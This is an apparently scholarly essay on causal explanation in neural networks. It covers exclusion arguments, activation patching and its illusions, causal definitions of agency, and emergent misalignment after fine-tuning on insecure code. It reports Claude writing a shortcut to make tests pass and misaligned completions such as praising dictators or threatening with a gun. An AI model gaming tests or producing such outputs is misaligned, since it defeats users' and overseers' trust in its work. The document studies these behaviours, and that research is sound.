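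Kim responded by asking what s contributes. He wrote that "there is only one causal process here", and he saw no reason why something that supervenes on a cause should count as a cause too. In his view, a mental state can have physical effects only if it is identical to their physical cause. This may be acceptable for a sum of activations, which nobody considers an additional part of the network, but it is harder to accept for anyone who wants "the review was positive" to name the same cause in runs with different activations.

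The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes two broad kinds of reply to the exclusion problem. Some philosophers revise the account of events and properties, and others revise the account of causation. Interventionism seems well suited to the second approach because it doesn't require identifying which variable produces the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016) explains in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that high-level features seem to meet the interventionist condition for being a cause as easily as physical ones.

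### Holding the neurons fixed

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that they do not meet it. His paper *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* bases an exclusion argument on Woodward's own conditions on interventions. The activations a and b cause y, but not by causing s, so a test of whether s causes y would have to change the sum s while holding a at 3 and b at 1. No such change is possible, so on these definitions s does not cause y.

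This argument assumes less than Kim's. It doesn't assume that the activations are sufficient for the output, so it would still apply if the network included random noise. It also doesn't assume that overdetermination is rare. Baumgartner describes two neurons, either of which can make a third one fire. Interventionism counts both as causes because an experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed. Nobody can do this with s, because a sum can't change while all its parts stay fixed.

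Woodward addressed mental causation in a 2008 paper that Baumgartner reads as weakening the theory. Woodward wrote that a causal claim is ill-defined, not false, if it depends on an intervention that is impossible for logical or conceptual reasons. Baumgartner replies that an ill-defined claim isn't true either, so this doesn't help someone who wants to say that the mental state causes the movement. He also considers a looser reading of the definition, on which X causes Y if Y would change in the event of an intervention on X. When no intervention is possible, this conditional is true by default, so the first human step on the Moon would be a cause of Neil Armstrong's step, although they are the same event.

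Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies more directly that exclusion arguments hold the wrong variables fixed. The activations determine the value of s, so they do not confound a test of s in the way a placebo effect can confound a drug trial. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, accordingly rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave the lower-level ones unchanged. We may set s to 0 by changing a and b, and if y changes as a result, s is a cause of y.

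Philosophers call an intervention that changes several variables at once "fat-handed". This is usually a fault, as with a drug that lowers blood pressure and also thins the blood. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini propose that any intervention that changes both a part and its whole must reach each along a separate causal path. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* objects that the paths cannot be separate if the part helps make up the whole. The two-neuron layer supports this objection, because setting a and b already sets s.

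If we accept Woodward's reply, no experiment can show that s has an influence on y in addition to that of the activations. Any experiment that changes s also changes a and b, and a graph with no arrow from s to y predicts the result equally well. This is a problem only for those who claim such an additional influence, because "changing the sentiment changes the verdict" can be true without it.

Keeping the strict condition has worse consequences. Baumgartner notes that his argument applies to any higher-level property whose base has effects, and in *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023), Reuben Stern and Benjamin Eva describe Kim's argument as a threat to large-scale properties in general. It would also rule out neurons in a language model as causes. An activation is a number that a chip stores as a pattern of electric charge, and more than one pattern can store the same number. If s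 is inert because it supervenes on a and b, then a and b are inert because they supervene on the charges. Someone who uses the argument to show that neurons are the real causes therefore has no obvious reason to stop applying it at the level of neurons.

Kim resisted this extension by pointing out that a ten-kilogram table has effects that none of its parts has. But all the parts together have those effects, and the activations were likewise supposed to exclude s together. I therefore think we should give up the strict condition.

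### An argument from probabilities

Alexander Gebharter defended exclusion in another way, using causal Bayesian networks. These are graphs in which each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. An arrow belongs in such a graph only if the cause changes the probability of the effect for at least some fixed values of the effect's other causes.

Gebharter treats supervenience formally like causation, so the graph has arrows from a and b to s. It does not need an arrow from s to y. Once we know that a is 3 and b is 1, we know that s is 4, so learning the value of s cannot change the probability of any value of y. Without that arrow, s is a by-product of the activations and has no effects.

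But the same test can remove the neurons' arrows. If we know s and b, we know a, so the arrow from a to y is redundant as long as the other two are in place. Since y is 2s, we could even remove the arrows from both a and b to y and keep only the one from s. The result would be a chain from the activations through the sentiment to the output, with no redundant arrows. We can't choose between the two graphs from the probabilities alone. Someone who prefers the graph without an arrow from s has assumed that neurons take priority over the sentiment.

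Stern and Eva also argue that Gebharter's version depends on unmotivated assumptions about how Bayesian networks relate to causal relevance. They then use these networks to develop a theory of causal inference for systems with several levels, in which higher-level variables can be causes.

In a later paper, *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) first strengthen the interventionist exclusion argument and then propose to escape it with a looser, probabilistic kind of supervenience. This might work for mental states that their physical base doesn't fully determine, but it cannot work for the strength of a sentiment direction, because the activations determine that strength exactly.

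### Proportional causes

Neither reply explains why we would ever prefer to cite the sentiment, but Stephen Yablo's 1992 account of proportionality does. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but being crimson would have been enough too. Its being red is proportional to the pecking because it includes what made the difference and nothing more. Scarlet is one way of being red, so nobody concludes that the red did not cause the pecking because the scarlet did. Yablo thought that mental states are related to physical states in much the same way.

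In the two-neuron layer, "a was 3 and b was 1" is too specific, like scarlet, because 4 and 0 would have given the same y. The proportional cause of y being 8 is therefore "s was 4". A coarser effect has a coarser proportional cause. For the model to prefer "great" to "terrible", it was enough that s was above zero.

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality depends on which variables we start with, and that interventionism places too few limits on them. Suppose we describe the triangle with a variable that has only two values, scarlet and blue. Pecking occurs when the value is scarlet but not when it is blue, so the variable predicts the effect perfectly and we have no reason to mention red. One reply is that a variable's values should cover every possibility, and this variable has no value for crimson. Patching experiments raise the same issue. If we test a network only on pairs of reviews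 that produce the activations (3, 1) and (−1, −3), those two patterns predict the verdict as well as the sentiment does. The sentiment has an advantage only when we also test other activations that represent positive sentiment.

The sentiment direction in real models is proportional to only some effects. In the invented reviews, moving the activity along it was enough to reverse the verdict, so it seems a good cause to cite for the choice between "great" and "terrible". For real reviews, it was enough only about half the time. Sentiment alone is the wrong cause to cite for the tone of the text that Llama writes, since Du and colleagues changed the tone without changing the sentiment.

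### Total cholesterol and sums of activations

Woodward's reply allows us to change s by changing a and b, but it doesn't specify how to change them. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines showed in 2004 why this can matter. In their example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. "Raise total cholesterol by ten points" is then an ambiguous manipulation, because some ways of doing it increase the risk and others reduce it.

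A sum of activations can have the same fault. Suppose a second network computes y = 3a − b instead of 2a + 2b. With a at 3 and b at 1, both networks give a y of 8. We now raise s from 4 to 6 in three ways:

| Change to the neurons | Change in y if y = 2a + 2b | Change in y if y = 3a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a rises by 2 | +4 | +6 |
| b rises by 2 | +4 | −2 |
| a and b each rise by 1 | +4 | +2 |

Raising s by 2 raises y by 4 in the first network, but in the second the effect depends on how the increase is divided between a and b. More generally, if y = ua + vb, changing the sum has an unambiguous effect only if u and v are equal. If the output is not a weighted sum, all pairs of activations with the same sum must produce the same output. A causal abstraction that maps pairs of activations to values of s is exact only if this condition holds for the activations it covers.

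Observation may not reveal the fault. If every review in a dataset raises a and b equally, then s predicts y perfectly in the second network too, with y rising one point for each point of s. The pattern breaks only when someone changes the mix of a and b, as a drug that acts only on HDL might change the mix within total cholesterol.

Patching along a direction settles the mix by convention. The experimenter changes the activity along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. For the direction in which a and b increase equally, this gives the last row of the table. But the convention comes from geometry, and inputs to the network may change the activity differently.

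### Patching an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. They designed a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons with the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

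Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are 1, 0 and 1, and we patch from a run in which the input was 5. If we patch the third neuron, the output becomes 5, as it should. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons, the first neuron's difference of 4 is split equally between them. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This result makes the direction seem to represent the input, but the patch works only by activating the second neuron, which is off in every ordinary run.

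Makelov and colleagues found what seems to be the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task like the one about who received the mango. They searched one layer of neurons for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. Patching the direction they found cut the right name's lead by 47%, while patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights ignore, the cut shrank to 13.5%. They call this an interpretability illusion. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total of activity that layers read from and add to. Patching a direction there cut the lead by 141%, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

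Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". In the network that copies its input, they apply the removal test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees does the copying. Part of that neuron's direction also has no effect on the output, because raising the third neuron by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove this part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction fails the test too. They conclude that the supposed illusion is a fact about geometry. Activity normally varies in ways that don't affect later layers, and a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

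Their figure depends on not stretching the remaining direction back to its full length before patching along it. If we stretch it, the output is 5 again, so the third neuron passes. But the direction halfway between the first and second neurons now passes too. Either way, the test fails to separate the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the direction in GPT-2 Small is too weak to need explaining, since it changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while they often see scores around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so a part matters if changing it consistently halves the answer's lead, even if that change alone rarely reverses the answer.

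The deeper disagreement is about which variables to use. Makelov and colleagues admit that we can describe the hidden layer of the copying network in rotated coordinates, where the supposedly illusory direction takes the role of the third neuron. For real models, they appeal to the boundaries between components, because the components seem to have different functions. They also concede that the layer in GPT-2 Small might contain two real representations of name order that cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could still find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

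Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state transfers everything the network computed there, requires no search, and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates within the layer. A learned direction often has the larger effect. The 110% that Tigges and colleagues reported is an example, because patching the whole layer would have scored exactly 100%.

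Patching a single direction can change the output more than patching all the neurons involved. Suppose the output is the sum of two neurons, a and b, and switching from a negative to a positive review raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. Patching both neurons then raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the change in the state (a alone) and the direction the output depends on (a and b equally) raises a by about 0.85 and b by about 0.35, so the output rises by about 1.2. The excess comes from b, which the review doesn't affect. The inactive pathway that Makelov and colleagues describe appears in its simplest form if the output depends only on b. Patching both neurons then does nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between a and b raises the output by 0.5.

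Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, if we ignore higher-order terms, the effects of patching parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Methods that reward larger effects tend to find such parts. In a small Qwen model, distributed alignment search found a sentiment direction in the final state that moved the verdict three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective of the search, to match the effect of replacing the input.

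This suggests that each side is right about a different causal claim. The direction in GPT-2 Small gives an experimenter some control over the answer, as Wu and colleagues argue. But patching the whole layer pushes the answer slightly the other way, so this control is poor evidence that the model normally gets information about which name came first from that layer.

### One graph for concepts and neurons

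The graph of neurons cannot treat s as a variable that we can set independently of a and b, but it can include s as a quantity defined by them, with the links marked as definitions instead of causes. Intervening on s then means changing a and b in some stated way. If the output depends only on s, every way of setting s to a given value has the same effect on the output, and "the sentiment changed the verdict" is true without qualification. Otherwise the claim has to specify the mix of changes to a and b.

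Alternatively, we can use a translation, which replaces the neurons with s and a companion variable that stays fixed when we set s. In the network with y = 3a − b, raising s by one raises y by one if the companion is a − b, and by three if it is b. The reasons for giving up Baumgartner's strict condition apply here too, though a defender of that condition would object that a and b still exist and still change.

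The exclusion argument therefore doesn't force us to choose between the concept and its neurons, and it gives little support to the independent-models answer. The graph of neurons determines the effect of every mix. It doesn't determine which mix someone means by "more positive", but that is because the claim is incomplete until it states the mix.

In a steering experiment, researchers set exactly how much each activation in a layer changes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector, each activation shifted in proportion to its entry in that vector. A discouraging message from a user might strengthen the "desperate" pattern by the same amount, but it would also change other activity, so its effect on cheating could be quite different.

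## When a trained system counts as an agent

One explanation of Claude's shortcut, its goal, still has no place in a causal graph. "Claude was trying to make the tests pass" seems to explain the code by the tests passing, which happened only after Claude had written it, and later events do not cause earlier ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests what such explanations could refer to instead. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

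### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

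A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by reaching the right square when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left. The total probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, so going right is worth 0.70. Going left is worth 0.30. The better choice changes if either the ice or the cheese reverses, but not if both do:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of right | Value of left |
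|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

An ordinary causal model of the mouse has the form choice → position → reward, and its rule for the choice is "go right". Suppose someone lowers the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1. An intervention leaves the other rules unchanged, so according to this model the mouse keeps going right and gets the cheese 30% of the time. But a mouse that knows about the change goes left and gets the cheese 70% of the time.

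A mechanised causal model avoids this error by turning the rules into variables. Each ordinary variable has one mechanism variable, which represents the rule that produces it. For the mouse, these are the policy (which produces the choice), the grip (0.75) and the odds (0.9). Mechanism variables can affect one another, and here arrows run from the grip and the odds to the policy. Setting the odds to 0.1 still leaves every other rule unchanged, but one of those rules now makes the policy depend on the odds. Modelling agents therefore requires more variables but no new notion of intervention.

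Agents violate an assumption that many machine learning researchers make, that changing one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The law relating altitude to temperature fits this assumption because it is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one, but a mouse's policy doesn't, because it depends on where people tend to put cheese.

The agent must also be able to find out about an intervention on a mechanism variable. If an experimenter pushes the mouse left once during many runs through the grid, only its position in that run changes, and the mouse cannot adapt. The mouse can learn if the experimenter changes the odds for every run. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) makes the same distinction between interventions before and after the players choose their policies, and treats the earlier ones as interventions on mechanism variables.

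### Finding goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues want to discover which parts of a system are agents without assuming the answer. To test for an arrow between two variables, an experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one and checks whether the other changes too. Repeating this for every pair, including mechanism variables, gives the whole graph.

A further test separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese with probability 0.9 wherever it ends up, and the mouse knows this. Left and right are now both worth 0.9, so the mouse's policy no longer depends on how slippery the floor is. The mouse therefore cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the odds of finding cheese cannot be removed in the same way, because the reward has no further effects in the model to cut off. That response disappears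 only if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, since the mouse then has no influence over the reward.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow with this last pattern terminal. If a terminal arrow runs from the odds to the policy, the reward is a utility (something the agent values for its own sake) and the choice is a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. With these labels, the causal graph becomes a game graph, a diagram that game theorists use to work out what players will do.

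The procedure gives the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent knows about the change and maximises its expected utility.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies chooses among them in a fixed order, so it never switches without a reason.
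- Terminal arrows lead only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

Kenton and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of graph can be converted into each other. Converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Starting from a mechanised graph, the round trip is guaranteed to return the original only if a game meeting the five assumptions could have produced that graph and every mechanism that responds to another also receives a terminal arrow. Game graphs cannot represent other links between mechanisms, such as the dependence of a recommender's scoring rule on how its users react.

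This translation is an exact map of the kind that the linked-models answer needs, but it preserves only arrows and labels, while the map for the pair-comparison network also preserved the result of each intervention. The guarantee also holds only if the system consists of perfect optimisers, which no trained system does. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

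The procedure can also fail in cases that matter in practice. It merges a robot and a human into a single agent if they share one utility, as they do in a well-known proposal for making robots helpful. It also misses a player that can influence its own payoff only through how another player adapts.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

The requirement to adapt excludes things that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. If someone replaces the heater a thermostat controls with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room gets cold, making the room colder. By the causal definition, the thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

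Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy to obtain more reward. If the cheese had usually been on the left during training, the program would have produced a mouse that goes left. But a frozen policy, which no longer learns, will keep going right wherever the cheese is. The training system is therefore an agent, while the frozen policy generally is not.

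This result separates two claims that "it goes right to get the cheese" combines. Getting cheese explains why training produced this policy, and the policy explains why the mouse goes right today. Both claims fit into one graph, in which the policy is a variable during training and a constant afterwards. The result may still seem odd, because the frozen mouse moves and the training program does not.

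### Language models with fixed weights

A language model in use also has fixed weights, yet its behaviour can change a great deal with what it reads. If a prompt describes the icy grid, a good model should answer "right", and if the prompt puts the cheese mostly on the left, it should answer "left". Its policy has adapted if "policy" means the rule it follows in the grid, but not if it means the function from every possible text to an answer.

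The broader reading could also exclude humans, because a person who reads a notice about the cheese could be following one fixed function from everything she has experienced to what she does next. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents and note that they can learn of a change by being told about it. By the same standard, a model with fixed weights can be an agent if information in its context leads it to adapt its behavior to what its actions will do.

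Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move through grids one step at a time towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. In one set of grids, the model needed a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

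The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. This resembles the test in which the mouse's position no longer affects its reward, and a model that valued the key only as a means of opening the door should have ignored it. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and three quarters of those led towards the key, though random wrong moves would sometimes do so too. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

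So the model's interest in the key was mostly but not entirely instrumental. The causal definition allows only a yes or a no, but this evidence comes in degrees. The model could also see the changes, since the whole grid was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would discover from experience that its actions had new effects. Arghal and colleagues showed the whole grid partly because the language models they tried did poorly when they saw only part of one.

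A system that fails to adapt may have the goal but lack the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by measuring how fully a model uses abilities it has already shown. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

If a model with fixed weights does adapt, something else in it must change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that aren't told which environment they are in. Suppose the mouse glimpses the cheese and then enters the middle square, which looks the same wherever the cheese is. The correct choice is worth 0.40 more than the wrong one. If the mouse loses at most 0.04 on average in either environment, it can choose wrongly at most 10% of the time. It must therefore go right at least 90% of the time in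 one environment and at most 10% in the other. Because its choice depends only on its memory, the probability of some set of memory states must differ by at least 80 percentage points between the two environments.

The theorem applies naturally to language models, though it is not specific to them. Their memory is the text so far and the activations computed from it, and the graph of inputs, weights and activations already includes both. A change of policy, in Kenton and colleagues' sense, would then be a change in the activations, which experimenters could look for and reverse.

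### What a capable agent must have learned

Adapting can require very little knowledge. A mouse that makes the best choice in all four rows of the table only has to know whether each probability is above or below one half. It counts as an agent without knowing that the probability is 0.9.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that chooses well after every one of a large set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They prove this by showing how to recover the model from the agent's choices. For example, a mouse might bet on where the cheese is instead of walking to it. The experimenter announces that she will put the cheese on the left with probability m and otherwise leave it to the usual odds, under which it is on the right with probability 0.9. A bet on the right then wins with probability 0.9 × (1 − m), which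 is above one half as long as m is below 4/9. A mouse that always bets well therefore switches sides at m = 4/9, and an observer who sees the switch can calculate the usual probability that the cheese is on the right as 0.5 ÷ (1 − 4/9), or 0.9.

With more variables, a series of such mixtures reveals the causal graph of everything that influences the reward, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly off. The proof assumes that the agent's decision, like a bet, doesn't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold more widely. It also assumes that the agent is told what has changed and does not retrain. A fixed policy that receives this information as an input can meet the condition, which again suggests that fixed weights don't rule out agency.

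Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many goals in an unchanging environment. Suppose the mouse can walk back to the middle, and we offer it two ways to succeed over 100 attempts to go right. It can end up on the right at most r times, or more than r times. When r is low the second is more likely, and when r is high the first is. A perfect agent switches between them at about r = 75, which reveals that its grip is 0.75. In general, if the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

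√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For a P of 0.75 and an n of 101, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent is perfect and 0.09 if it succeeds half as often as a perfect agent would. If the agent pursues only goals that it can reach in one step, its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities. In an artificial environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to less general agents.

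Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and environment, so nobody can adjust it until it finds the desired answer, as researchers can with the alignment maps they fit to networks. But the procedure recovers how the environment works, not how the agent chooses. Although the policy contains this information, the agent need not use it to plan. To show that a network plans with a world model, researchers would still have to find the model in the activations and change it. Richens and colleagues warn that even this test may be circular, because someone who expects sensible behaviour after the change has already assumed that the agent has a causal model.

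### One agent or two

Suppose an actor-critic, a common kind of reinforcement learner, controls the mouse. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. With the usual ice and cheese, a well-trained critic predicts 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the actor goes right.

If the odds reverse, the critic's scores reverse and the actor goes left. But if we hold the critic's scores fixed and then reverse the odds, the actor still goes right, because it responds only to the critic's scores. In the detailed graph, Kenton and colleagues therefore find two agents with different utilities, neither of which is the reward itself. The actor's utility is the score of the action it picks. The critic's utility is minus the squared difference between that score and the actual reward, so it is higher the closer the two are.

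If we leave out the critic and both of these utilities, only the action, the position and the reward remain. The policy for the action now responds directly to the odds, and the procedure finds a single agent whose utility is the reward.

Both graphs are accurate, and the detailed one explains the coarse one. In the coarse graph, "the policy responds to the odds" means that it responds when the critic is free to change. In the detailed graph, the absence of a direct arrow means that the policy doesn't respond when the critic is fixed. These are different experiments, and the detailed graph gives the result of both. But using fewer variables is safe only if we choose them carefully. For example, a third graph that treats the critic as the only agent wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

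Another of Kenton and colleagues' examples shows how the same word can refer to different variables. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. But removing the blueprint changes the meaning of the thermometer's mechanism variable, from how builders turn blueprints into thermometers to which thermometers get built.

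We can sometimes derive the coarse graph from the detailed one step by step. Kenton and colleagues do this for a program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. In the detailed graph, the first choice and its payout influence the policy for the second choice. They remove the first choice and payout, so that an arrow runs directly from the payout rule to the later policy, and then merge the policies and payout rules of the two rounds. The result is the mechanised graph of a single agent whose goal is a high payout. They leave a general method for simplifying game graphs to future work, so the linked-models answer still lacks a theory here, although it has examples.

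### Whether agency is relative

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each of these conditions, they argue, requires a choice:

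- **Boundary.** When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. We can also draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network or only its last layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on the causal variables we use, as Kenton and colleagues' examples show.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. Any behaviour at all is consistent with a reward that is always zero.
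- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument and don't offer a formal proof. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for goals. The zero reward fits a mouse that always goes right, but not one that switches sides when the cheese moves. If every outcome is worth nothing, the mouse has no reason to switch, and Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't switch without a reason. The thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fails the same test because it never adapts. Experiments can therefore rule out many goals that fit the observed behavior.

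Frame-dependence alone doesn't support the independent-models answer, even though different frames lead to different verdicts and no frame is the correct one. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and an exact rule converts one speed into the other. Supporting the independent-models answer would require two frames that imply different results for the same intervention, and none of these four conditions provides such a case. For example, people who disagree about whether a fixed policy is adaptive can agree on what it will do for every input and that its weights won't change.

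Goals come closest to needing a separate causal model. If we leave the reward out of the mouse's graph, position becomes the utility, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right for its own sake. Adding the reward corrects this. But a still larger model might show that the mouse wants the cheese only because it is hungry, and if we can always add variables, we may never be able to determine from a graph what the mouse ultimately wants. This limits the causal definition, but it doesn't show that a separate causal model would settle the matter, since "ultimately" may have no fixed meaning here. We can still test the claim that the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese.

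The case therefore supports at most the linked-models answer. Even someone who prefers one graph can accept all the verdicts, if the graph includes the mechanism variables and they state which variables each verdict is relative to.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do: from its physical properties (the physical stance), from how it was designed to operate (the design stance), or from its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). On his view, calling something an agent roughly means that the intentional stance is useful for understanding it.

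Attributing a goal to a system can help predict its behavior even if the system wouldn't adapt to a change in what its actions do. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts an ordinary thermostat well until someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The causal definition requires such predictions to hold after that kind of change. Usefulness also depends on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate every activation of a language model would have less need to mention its goals, but that wouldn't affect whether the model would adapt.

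In 2018 Orseau and colleagues made the stance more precise by asking whether an objective allows a shorter description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues reply that this test doesn't work for a mouse that makes a single choice between left and right, because no description could be much shorter than "right". The test also considers only what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe could pass.

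Abel and colleagues suggest using the stance differently, to choose between frames by how well they predict and explain. This fits well with the causal definition, because usefulness can help us decide whether to model the actor and critic separately, and experiments then determine what is true of the model we chose.

For Claude's shortcut, this means the goal explanation refers to something measurable. Researchers could tell Claude that the tests will include lists with unequal steps, on which the shortcut fails. If Claude then stopped writing the shortcut, that would be evidence that it had written it to pass the tests. Researchers could also tell Claude that the user will ignore the test results and read only the code. If Claude then stopped trying to make the code pass, passing was a means to something else, such as satisfying the user.

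## Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The steering experiments on Claude's "desperate" pattern changed the model's activations but not its training. Researchers who study emergent misalignment change both, so they can ask whether a cause in training acts through a particular feature of the network or in some other way.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with a reply that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes.

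Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when the requests said the code was for a security course. The cause is therefore the combination of the code and the request.

The measured size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) adds that Betley's team picked the eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

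### Which models become misaligned

Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and then trained twelve open models, each with two random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Two models became significantly worse with both seeds, three with one seed, and seven with neither. These counts may exaggerate how erratic the effect is. For example, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other. Only the second result was significant, but scores can differ this much by chance.

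Only models with more than 200 billion weights showed the effect with both seeds, but this threshold seems to hold only for insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time.

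The result of the teaching control has not replicated in every experiment. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases. With an educational framing added to the same code, the rate was 4.5% to 8.0%.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the effect to overtraining. In the code runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before it appeared, so stopping early would have prevented most of it. But in models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of the task. Some of the test questions are about safety and harm, which bad medical advice affects directly, so the overtraining account fits the code results better than the medical ones.

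### Persona features

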